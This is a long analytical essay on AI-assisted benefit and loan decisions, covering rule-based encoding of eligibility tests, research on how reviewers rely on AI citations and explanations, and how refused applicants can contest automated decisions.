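Leonelli's "glassbox" proposal, from June 2026, would put a Bayesian network between the language model and the decision. The network is a diagram of variables, such as employment and income, with probabilities for how each depends on the others. Experts would set it up in advance, and the language model's readings of the file would shift the probabilities without fixing them. In Leonelli's hypothetical benefit claim, the model reads that the applicant is unemployed but finds unclear signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, the model rechecks the income evidence, and the applicant ends up with an 87% probability of being eligible. That figure is illustrative, and nobody has tested the design. Leonelli also says that nobody yet knows how to turn a language model's output into the probabilities the network needs. A network that gives less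 weight to unlikely combinations of facts will also tend to discount true accounts from people in unusual circumstances.

### The mobility benefit as a written rule

The 50-metre test is easy to encode:

pay if and only if distance ≤ 50

The outcome then depends on the value that the system enters for the distance.

| Evidence | Distance entered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June report: "30 metres" | 30 | Pay |
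| January letter, read as showing that she can walk further than 50 metres | More than 50 | Refuse |
| January letter as the doctor wrote it | Unknown | Undecided |

The official and the claimant now disagree about one cited fact, so they don't have to argue about the model's reasoning. Anyone who opens the letter can see that it gives no distance. When a record gives no number, however, VERDICT lets its language model judge directly whether the patient meets the threshold. An agency should turn that option off, because it would let the model infer "more than 50 metres" from the mention of the shop.

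VERDICT's three labels don't cover a file with two conflicting documents. If the agency's software gave a solver both distances as facts, no solution could satisfy them. Software that treats every such failure as ineligibility would then refuse the claimant because her documents conflict. The agency should add a fourth label, "disputed", run the rule once with each value, and show the official both results with their sources. This still depends on the system finding the June report.

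A benefits agency has an advantage over VERDICT, which has to translate new criteria for every trial. The agency applies the same rule to thousands of claims, so its lawyers can write the formal version themselves and test it on past cases. If the government changes the limit from 50 metres to 20, the agency changes one number, and a language model can't keep applying the old limit from memory.

### Where the design breaks down

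Some legal standards are too open-ended for a formula. Suppose the benefit rule also ignored any distance that the claimant could walk only with "unreasonable discomfort". A developer could add a yes-or-no field for this, but if a language model filled it in, the decision would rest on an unexplained judgment, and the solver would only derive the result from it. The official should fill in the field herself and give her reasons, with the system supplying the relevant passages.

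Images are difficult for a different reason. A hospital can write a rule about a tumour's size, but no written rule leads from the pixels of a scan to the presence of a tumour. Highlighting the part of an image that influenced a model doesn't supply one. Rudin shows two highlighted maps of the same picture, one for evidence of a Siberian husky and one for evidence of a flute, and they look almost the same. She believes that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but such models still wouldn't derive the finding from a written rule. The hospital can apply its size rule to a measurement that a radiologist has confirmed, but the derivation then starts from the radiologist's finding.

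The loan refusal is based on a prediction about repayment, which can't be derived from a statute. A solver could perfectly apply the rule "refuse if the score is above 0.50", but the man's complaint is about the score. An interpretable model would let him see the whole formula and spot a wrong input. Its weights would still come from how other borrowers behaved, so he would have no text to cite if he thought they were wrong for him. Parts of a lending decision can follow written rules, such as a cap on repayments as a share of income. The bank can derive those parts from his payslips and its own policy, and use the score only for the rest.

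## How human reviewers use sources and explanations

Accurate citations and clear explanations protect people only if the reviewer uses them well. A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation, which is called overreliance, or reject a correct one. Automation bias makes the first mistake more likely. Researchers have tested how sources and explanations affect both mistakes, and a display that reduces one can increase the other.

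### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In one example, a computer outputs that a maze has a way through, which would take a person some time to check. If the computer also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She then accepts the correct answers quickly and spends her time on the mazes where the drawn path fails.

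Most explanations don't show the reader whether the answer is right. Suppose a system wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it, which praise the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the system, but the reader has to finish the review to discover that the reviewer hated the film.

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 earlier results, asking whether people with an AI system and its explanations did better than either the people or the system alone. In 21 cases they did not. In three they did, but they also did when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, which included maze solving and trivia questions, the explanation let people check the answer. People could not use the explanation this way in the other 24, which included studies of lending, pretrial detention and sepsis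 treatment. Most of those studies used feature attributions.

The theory may fit the results so well partly because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results of the studies they were classifying. Two of the studies asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave them written rationales. Fok and Weld count one as allowing verification and the other as not, apparently because people could question the system in the first. The table makes their theory plausible, but testing it would require classifying the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

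*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study that fits the theory. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the system's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. Even with the map, the surgeons had to decide for themselves what those areas showed.

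A variation on the maze with three exits is closer to the benefit case. Suppose the computer says that the second exit is nearest and draws the path to it. The path is real, but it doesn't show whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three, though they haven't tested this. The link to the January letter is like the single path, because the official also needs the June report to verify the refusal.

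Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. This is right for the benefit claim, but harder to apply to the loan because nobody can verify a prediction about repayment when the bank makes it. An explanation that attributes the prediction to the man's debts may persuade a loan officer who already thinks he owes too much, even though she can check only that the debts are his, not that he would have defaulted.

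### Sources and explanations compared

Language models usually add supporting detail to an answer without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call this detail an explanation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, although it supports the answer and may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Users often miss the difference. In a preliminary study, nine of 16 people who worked with ChatGPT thought that its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Two of them thought so because it cited sources.

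In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half had an explanation and half had three links to sources, so each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The table shows how often their final answers were correct.

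| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether or not it was right. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But even with sources alone, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their protection against wrong answers.

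Which format works best overall depends on how often the model is right. Let p be that share. If the rates in the table stay fixed, the percentage of correct decisions is

explanation and sources: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

sources only: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

The two are equal when 6.5p = 8.7(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.57, so giving people both sources and an explanation is better than giving them sources alone when the model is right more than about 57% of the time. By the same calculation, an explanation alone is better than sources alone above about 75%.

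Most systems an agency would consider buying are right more often than that, so the calculation seems to favour adding explanations. But it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the first threshold rises from 57% to 80%. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the model is. Kim and colleagues never told participants whether Theta had been right, and people who learn that a system rarely fails will probably check it less.

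Based on the same figures, if a model were right 90% of the time, people who saw both an explanation and sources would make the correct decision in about 74% of cases, while someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would be right in 90%. The participants' own judgment helped when Theta was wrong, but they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers.

That result may not hold for professionals. The participants were laypeople, and the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. An official who handles mobility claims every day knows more about her subject and can open the whole file. The sources in the experiment were also unusually good, since all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Links to irrelevant pages might have made people trust wrong answers more.

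Contradictions in the explanation helped people spot wrong answers a little. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is only about half. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. They still accepted about 70% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations.

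### How often people open a source

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Most people who opened a source therefore still gave the wrong answer. Those who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure the effect of reading the sources.

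Being watched seems to make people check sources more often. In the preliminary study, where participants talked through their work on a video call, they checked sources in 64% of the cases that included them. Participants in the online experiment did so in 26%. An agency that watches a few officials try out a new system should therefore expect less checking once they use it alone.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded even less checking in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and for some the links were random ones left over from other people's questions. Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address.

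In one experiment, citations raised trust in an answer even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust about as much as five. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts. The researchers found the relevant links by running a web search on the finished answer, so even those links didn't show where the answer came from. The experiment shows that a citation can reassure people who never look at it, but it measured trust and not accuracy, so it can't show how many participants believed something false.

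*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several chatbots. ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of everyday chatbot conversations. It examined how users replied when the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. These challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five replies to checkable claims or recommendations, the most sceptical tenth had a rate above 70%.

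That result measures something different from the click rates, though it looks more encouraging. It counts users as checking if they ask "Are you sure?", even though they are only asking the system that made the claim. The records also don't show who opened a link or looked elsewhere, and they can't include people who read an answer and left.

Biswas and Lin also found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the chatbots' answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. A phrase such as "according to official guidance" gives the reader no source to open. The true gap between the two figures is probably smaller, because their software sometimes mistook other wording for an appeal to authority and the collections of answers may have lost links that users originally saw. Only 0.5% of the answers from Perplexity, a search tool, contained a web address, whereas Kim and colleagues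 got five to ten sources with every answer they requested from it.

These results are a problem for any safeguard that depends on a reviewer being able to check the AI's output. The FDA's exemption for clinical software, for example, requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. If clinicians behave like the people in these studies, many won't review it even though they can.

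### Physicians and citations that seem to support the answer

Professionals do better in some respects. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering a question. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

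The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. In all, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

The study can't show how much of this gain came from the citations, because it had no comparison group that saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered the question without help. It also used only questions for which CORA had rated its search results sufficient, so the gain could be smaller when the search fails.

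The most worrying finding concerns the cases where exactly one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right at first.

| First answers | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases | Adopted it in 17 of 50 |
| CORA wrong, physician right | Kept her own answer in 8 of 23 cases | Kept it in 23 of 25 |

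When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA, but almost never if none did. The cited passages could look convincing because they were about the right disease or drug, but they didn't establish the answer, and the January letter has the same weakness.

These numbers are so small that if three of those 15 decisions had gone the other way, physicians would have resisted wrong advice in 48% of the cases with apparent support, not 35%. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The difference between the two columns is still too large to dismiss as chance.

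The cause of the difference is less clear. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure of her own answer may have been readier both to find the passage convincing and to change her mind. In that case her doubt, rather than the citation, would explain some of the pattern. The researchers propose an experiment to separate the effects of doubt and citations by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic.

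The table also shows why physicians followed apparent support. When they saw such support and exactly one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Fok and Weld would call it reasonable to defer to a system that is more likely to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong. They give the example of two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom later defaults. A loan officer who relies on the same prediction for both has made the same choice twice, so it makes little sense to call only one of them overreliance.

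The physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. In the cases covered by the table, they failed to adopt CORA's correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer 17 times. More than half of the missed corrections came when no citation seemed supportive, although CORA was right in two-thirds of all such cases. Better passages could have prevented some of these mistakes, while a general warning to distrust the system would probably have led to more of them.

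Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians did not simply defer to the computer, because the physicians kept their correct answers in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. But they also cite research in which wrong automated advice led clinicians to overturn correct decisions, including one study where the clinicians had been trained in using AI. In another study, heat maps on medical images led radiologists to defer more quickly to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Automation bias is therefore a risk for trained professionals, and its strength depends partly on what the system displays next to its answer.

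### Doubts that don't change the work

A better display can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that breaks an answer into separate claims, marks those the sources don't support, and shows relevant claims from the sources that the answer leaves out. In principle, this is what the official needs to notice the missing June report.

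Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written texts about four papers on the exploration of Mars, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary links to source passages. They trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with ordinary links. But they kept about as much of the AI's text either way. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

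More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant reported relying more on the AI because of the time limit and spending less time revising and checking. An official with a daily quota of claims faces similar time pressure.

The study is weaker evidence about errors than about trust. It measures reliance by counting changed words, so correcting one crucial number barely affects the result, while rewriting a sound paragraph for style looks like healthy scepticism. Someone who checked every claim and found nothing wrong would appear to have relied on the AI completely. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing and others because the system's delays kept them from engaging with it. A benefits agency should not treat a drop in officials' trust ratings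 as evidence that they catch more mistakes.

### Review procedures and the evidence for them

The most direct precaution is for the official to reach her own view before she sees the recommendation. She would read the file, note the claimant's walking distance and where she found it, and only then open the system's output. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an AI explanation before forming a view became anchored to it. The evidence for anchoring is fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that judging first prevents bad decisions. Every physician in the CORA study judged first, and they still gave up correct answers. Nobody knows whether judging first helped them, because the study had no group that saw CORA's answer from the start.

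Judging first also creates a record, so the agency can see when an official changed her mind and send those cases to a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation. In the CORA study, physicians changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 133 of 736 decisions, so reviewing only such changes would take much less time than reviewing every decision. This review would miss cases where the official and the system made the same mistake from the beginning.

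The agency can also replace the single recommendation with evidence for and against each outcome. Fok and Weld describe this as a way to keep people active in the decision and less likely to fix on one option. In the benefit case, the official would have to choose between the letter and the report. The reasoning is strong, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest test among these experiments is PaperTrail, which displayed omitted claims. It changed trust but not the amount of editing. Choosing between two short passages is much easier than revising a 300-word text about four papers, so the result might be better for a benefit claim.

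Making the reviewer answer a question before she can continue is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques meant to slow people down and make them think. According to Fok and Weld, these techniques can improve accuracy but take more time and effort, and people may like them less. The wording of the question probably matters. The CORA physicians had to say whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer, but this didn't protect them when a passage was merely on the right topic. The question could instead require an official to enter the distance stated in the passage, and she would find that the January letter doesn't state one. This is a plausible improvement, but none of these studies tested it.

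Passages should appear on the screen, not behind a link. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could open it within the page. This change is easy to make, and the low click rates support it. However, the CORA physicians saw the passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, so a visible passage can still mislead.

Warnings about uncertainty work better when they point to something specific. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one version of the system marked its uncertainty about individual relationships stated in an answer. People using it clicked on links 20.4% of the time when the answer was wrong and 11.8% when it was right. With no markings, or with markings on individual words, people checked right and wrong answers about equally often. Even with the relationship markings, people didn't click on links in about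 four out of five cases where the answer was wrong.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could reduce overreliance. Marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced it, but often took extra time and didn't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. Reviewers need time to use any of these measures. If an agency adds a checking step but keeps the same daily quota, reviewers are likely to click through it without reading.

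An agency can run a modest trial to learn how its own officials will behave with its own files, which no published experiment can show. The agency would take closed cases in which the right outcome is known, prepare some with wrong recommendations, and randomly assign each case to the present screen or a new one. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting the results separately for cases where the system is wrong, because an overall accuracy figure can obscure those results. If officials now reject 35% of wrong recommendations and the new screen would raise this to 65%, about 45 wrong recommendations in each group would give the agency roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more if a few officials handled most of the cases. The trial should also include plenty of correct recommendations, because officials who come to expect a mistake in every file will start rejecting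 everything.

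## How an affected person can contest the decision

Reviewers will let some wrong recommendations through, and the person refused may be the only one with a reason to look for the mistake. She can contest the decision by arguing that it was wrong when the organisation made it, or seek recourse by finding out what to change so that her next application succeeds.

Confusing contestation with recourse can be expensive. In the loan case, the bank could truthfully tell the man that he would have got the loan with debts of €14,000 or less. He owes €40,000, so he would have to repay €26,000 to follow this advice. If three of his four recorded missed payments belong to a customer with the same name, he would be repaying that money to make up for a clerical error. The advice gives him no reason to check the missed payments, because recourse starts from the assumption that the refusal was correct.

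People want both help with an appeal and advice on how to improve. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public views on automated decisions, one participant called the explanation the foundation of an appeal. Another thought such advice sometimes mattered more than an appeal.

### Grounds of challenge

The proof a person needs depends on what she thinks went wrong. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders who scrutinise AI in American courts, also notes that the information people need varies with who they are and what they are contesting.

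| Ground | Cited sources | Explanation or rerun of the computation | Evidence about the system as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | Main proof: the original record shows the right value | Shows whether correcting it changes the result | Not needed |
| Missing evidence | Main proof, if the person can see the whole file or supply the document | Can show where the system lost it | Shows whether other people have the same problem |
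| The wrong rule or an outdated one | Main proof: the text in force on the relevant date | Shows whether the right rule changes the result | Not needed |
| An inference that doesn't follow | Main proof: the passage compared with the conclusion | Seldom needed | Not needed |
| An improper factor | Seldom enough | Main proof: a rerun that changes only that factor | Can also prove it, through a pattern of outcomes |
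| A model unreliable for people like this one | Can show how the person differs from most others | A weak hint at best | Main proof: error rates for similar people, or disagreement among equally good models |
| An unjust rule | Show what the rule requires | Shows that the rule decided the case | Main proof: the rule's purpose and its effects |

A factual error justifies reversing a decision only if it changed the outcome, so the man needs both the correct payment record and a new score calculated from it. When a system applies written rules, a list of the conditions that decided the case, such as VERDICT's pivotal conditions, shows the person which facts are worth disputing.

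A refusal can cite its sources accurately and follow sound reasoning but still apply an unjust rule. For example, someone who can walk 60 metres but then has to lie down for an hour would be refused under a rule that applicants must be unable to walk 50 metres, and her complaint would be about the rule. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that explanations should therefore also cover why an organisation built and deployed the system.

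### Why explanations rarely overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods can't show that a particular decision was wrong. They distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. **Normative contestability.** The decision gets the underlying fact wrong. For example, the bank refused someone who would have repaid.
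2. **Epistemic contestability.** The decision is not the one that the person's true data warrant under the bank's own limit on risk.
3. **Somewhere contestability.** The model decides wrongly for some record close to the person's, but perhaps not for the person's own.
4. **Somewhere inaccuracy.** The model's estimate is wrong for some record close to the person's, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision.

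Only normative or epistemic contestability gives the bank a reason to reverse the refusal. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own aims, whether or not they are fair.

To find an error from an explanation, the applicant has to notice that it conflicts with a common-sense rule, such as that similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found a refused applicant in the German Credit data whom the model would have approved for a loan of 1,382 instead of 1,344. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so something is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether the mistake is the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

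In a slightly adapted version of their proof, x is each applicant's true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The refused applicant can fairly complain that the model treats two similar people differently. But the bank should have refused them both, so correcting the error wouldn't get her approved.

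Similar results have been proved for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME can show that a field pushes the score in an implausible direction, but this proves only that the model's estimate is wrong for some nearby case. Anchors finds a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always decides the same way, which can show that the decision is wrong for some nearby case.

The proofs are convincing, but they cover less than the paper's title suggests. They leave out ethical grounds for contesting a decision, such as discrimination, where one counterfactual can be powerful evidence. The German Credit example also uses a poor model, which classified about 68% of test cases correctly, when approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%. An applicant who showed that a model was this poor would have good reason to demand an audit, even without proof that her own refusal was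 wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The most straightforward is evidence that the data was wrong. A bank that trusts its model has to accept the model's result for the corrected record, so the researchers want applicants to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

They also want applicants to be able to submit relevant facts that the model never considered. They offer a proof that ideal decisions are wrong no more often, on average, when they are based on more evidence. As stated, the proof holds only if the bank's cutoff is 50%. With other cutoffs, more evidence reduces the total cost of the mistakes, weighted as the cutoff implies, but can increase their number. In practice, the bank has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that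 it matters.

### When equally accurate models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank repeats the training with different choices until it has 100 models that meet its standards, and 70 of them refuse the man while 30 approve him. If he should get the loan, 70 models are wrong about him. If he shouldn't, 30 are. Either way, at least 30% are wrong:

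P(a model is wrong about him) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

This assumes that his data are correct and that the bank's model is a random pick from the models the bank could have trained. The models are most likely to disagree about a person whose score is near the cutoff, or whose score varies widely between models, as it may if the training data contained few similar people.

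The 30% figure is a lower bound on the chance that the training process would produce a model that misjudges the man. It isn't the chance that this refusal is wrong, because it doesn't show whether the bank's model is one of the mistaken ones. The bound also can't exceed 50%, so it can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. If all 100 models refuse him, the bound is zero, even though they may share a fault from the same training data.

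Freiesleben and colleagues argue more convincingly that a bank with no reason to prefer its model to the 30 that approve him has no good reason to insist on the refusal. The bank could reply that the 70 refusals are a reason. Predictive multiplicity is therefore a strong reason for a person to review the application again, but a weaker reason than wrong data for reversing the decision. Using it also costs the bank more, since every model has to meet the bank's standards for fairness and accountability.

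### What counterfactuals can contest

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard of evidence. A counterfactual must reveal a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision should change. They are therefore more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, though the two papers don't contradict each other.

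Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to demand a review, even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination case after employers used personality tests to reject him for low-skill service jobs. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the result and didn't affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs helped to establish this.

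A counterfactual that reveals discrimination can be hard to find. A model that rejects a Black woman might also reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but offer her an interview if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes to three yes-or-no factors takes seven tests, and ten factors take 1,023. Counterfactuals meant for recourse won't reveal this discrimination, because they leave out things that people can't change. An organisation that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can also avoid the damaging ones.

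Counterfactuals are less useful against other errors. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet points him in the right direction, but the evidence of the error is his diagnosis, and he needs some medical knowledge to connect the two. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to state a limit that she already meets, so it would be simpler to show her the record.

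Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals, with a case worker to help them choose which ones. The number of tests would have to be limited, because someone with enough results could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Case workers are expensive, but without them, people who already have lawyers would be best able to use the tests.

Even a well-chosen counterfactual may not persuade the person who hears the appeal. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues showed judges counterfactuals for a pretrial risk score. Once the judges understood the counterfactuals, they ignored them, explaining that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. These judges were not hearing appeals, but the study suggests that applicants should support any counterfactual with evidence about themselves.

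### What people and regulators ask for

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses 65 public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The submissions describe a familiar appeals process, in which people learn that a decision has been made, get an explanation and know how to request a review, often by a human. Many submitters wanted people to be able to challenge a system's design and training data as well as its output. Some asked for laws to limit the use of trade secrets to block scrutiny. But the submissions gave little detail about what an explanation should contain. They also came mostly from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people who have been refused something want.

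For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about a French algorithm that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud. The experts distinguished a description of how a system works from a justification of its decisions, and one pointed out that a description doesn't show that a decision is correct. The experts thought neither explanations nor appeals would help if the system existed to punish people, if it disproportionately targeted vulnerable groups, or if the ways to complain outside court were hidden or missing. Some worried that a well-run appeals process would attract more requests than an agency could handle.

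The benefit claimant can contest the decision without knowing how the model works or why it reached that decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the GDPR, therefore goes too far in claiming that people in general must know both to contest an automated decision.

### Who wins

None of these studies gave some people sources and others explanations, then compared how often each group successfully contested a decision. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), which collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the 120 cases that had ended, claimants with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those with no access succeeded in one of 11.

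Stewart acknowledges that the gap doesn't show that access causes success. People with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain evidence. How Stewart sorted the cases may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such claimants probably had better cases anyway. He coded all the cases himself, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were ongoing.

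People with full access to the evidence can still lose. All six claims against online platforms failed this way, because a US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability. In other cases, people can succeed without knowing how the system reached any single decision. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup because the company's results showed that its software systematically rejected older applicants.

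Winning one appeal may not change the system that made the decision. For four years, Australia's robodebt scheme matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent people automated debt notices. The notices pressed people to prove they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. As Lyons and colleagues describe, a tribunal overturned some of the debts, but the government kept using the system. Many people had never contested their notices by the time a class action led the government to concede the scheme was unlawful.

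Organisations also resist challenges to their AI systems. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 challenges and found that organisations denied responsibility or harm, restricted ways to complain, avoided scrutiny, or made small concessions to gain time. Success was often partial or reversible. The study used well-documented, prominent cases, so ordinary appeals may go differently. Its advice to frame a challenge around procedural rights, not only as a technical dispute, suits the benefit claimant, who can more easily prove that the organisation ignored a physiotherapist's report than that its model is biased.

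### The benefit appeal

The claimant receives a refusal that cites the January letter. She requests her file and finds the June report in it. She can argue that the letter doesn't support the refusal and that the report contradicts it. She could also add a map showing how close the shop is to her door, and on this evidence she should win.

Her appeal is harder if the June report never reached the agency. The refusal would look the same, and she might assume the official had read the report and rejected it. The agency can prevent this by sending every refused claimant a list of all documents it held, including those the system didn't cite. She would notice that the report was missing and send her own copy.

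Even after she wins, she can't tell whether the search missed the report or the model gave it too little weight, whether her nationality affected the recommendation, or how many other people the same fault has harmed. She doesn't need this information to get her benefit, but the agency needs it to avoid repeating the mistake. It should trace the cause of every successful appeal in its logs and look for similar refusals.

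### The loan appeal

The man receives the main reasons for his refusal and perhaps a counterfactual about his debts. Neither is likely to show that three of the missed payments belong to someone else. He needs to see the value recorded in each field and the accounts that value came from. He can then prove the error with his bank statements. The bank can rerun the model with the correct count, which is enough to get him the loan.

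If all four missed payments are his, he has a much weaker case. He can explain that his employer paid him late and that he has since changed jobs. This might persuade a loan officer, but no calculation shows how much it should lower his score. He can also ask whether other equally accurate models would have approved him, though the bank may never have trained any.

He still can't see how the model treated similar applicants, or whether it is less accurate for people like him. He also can't prove that he would have repaid a loan he never received. Even if he built a good repayment record elsewhere, the bank could attribute it to a change in his circumstances rather than an error in its original estimate.

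### Confidential sources

Suppose the benefit refusal also relies on a neighbour's confidential report that the claimant walks to the bus stop. The official can open the report but the claimant can't, so the citation doesn't help her. The agency could withhold the neighbour's name but tell her the date, the place and what the neighbour claims to have seen. She might then be able to show that she was in hospital that day, or that the bus stop is only 40 metres away.

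*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that whoever reviews a contested decision must have a right to see the record, and that the organisation must not be able to take that right away. An independent reviewer could then check whether the agency's summary of the neighbour's report is fair. But the reviewer doesn't know where the claimant was that day. If the agency can't disclose enough for the claimant to respond, it shouldn't treat the report as decisive. Trade secrets raise a similar problem for the loan applicant, although under the GDPR a data protection authority or court decides what he may see.

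### The cost of reading a long file

The right to see a file is of little use to someone who can't read all of it. At two minutes a page, a 400-page file takes more than 13 hours, and a sick claimant may need much longer. Paying an adviser to read it could cost more than several months of the benefit.

Reviewers also need time to investigate an appeal. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform, 19 of which overturned the original decision. Those 19 took an average of 4.89 investigative steps, compared with 2.00 for the rest. The sample is small, and some appeals may have needed more steps to resolve. Still, a reviewer who has time for only two steps will probably leave some wrong decisions in place.

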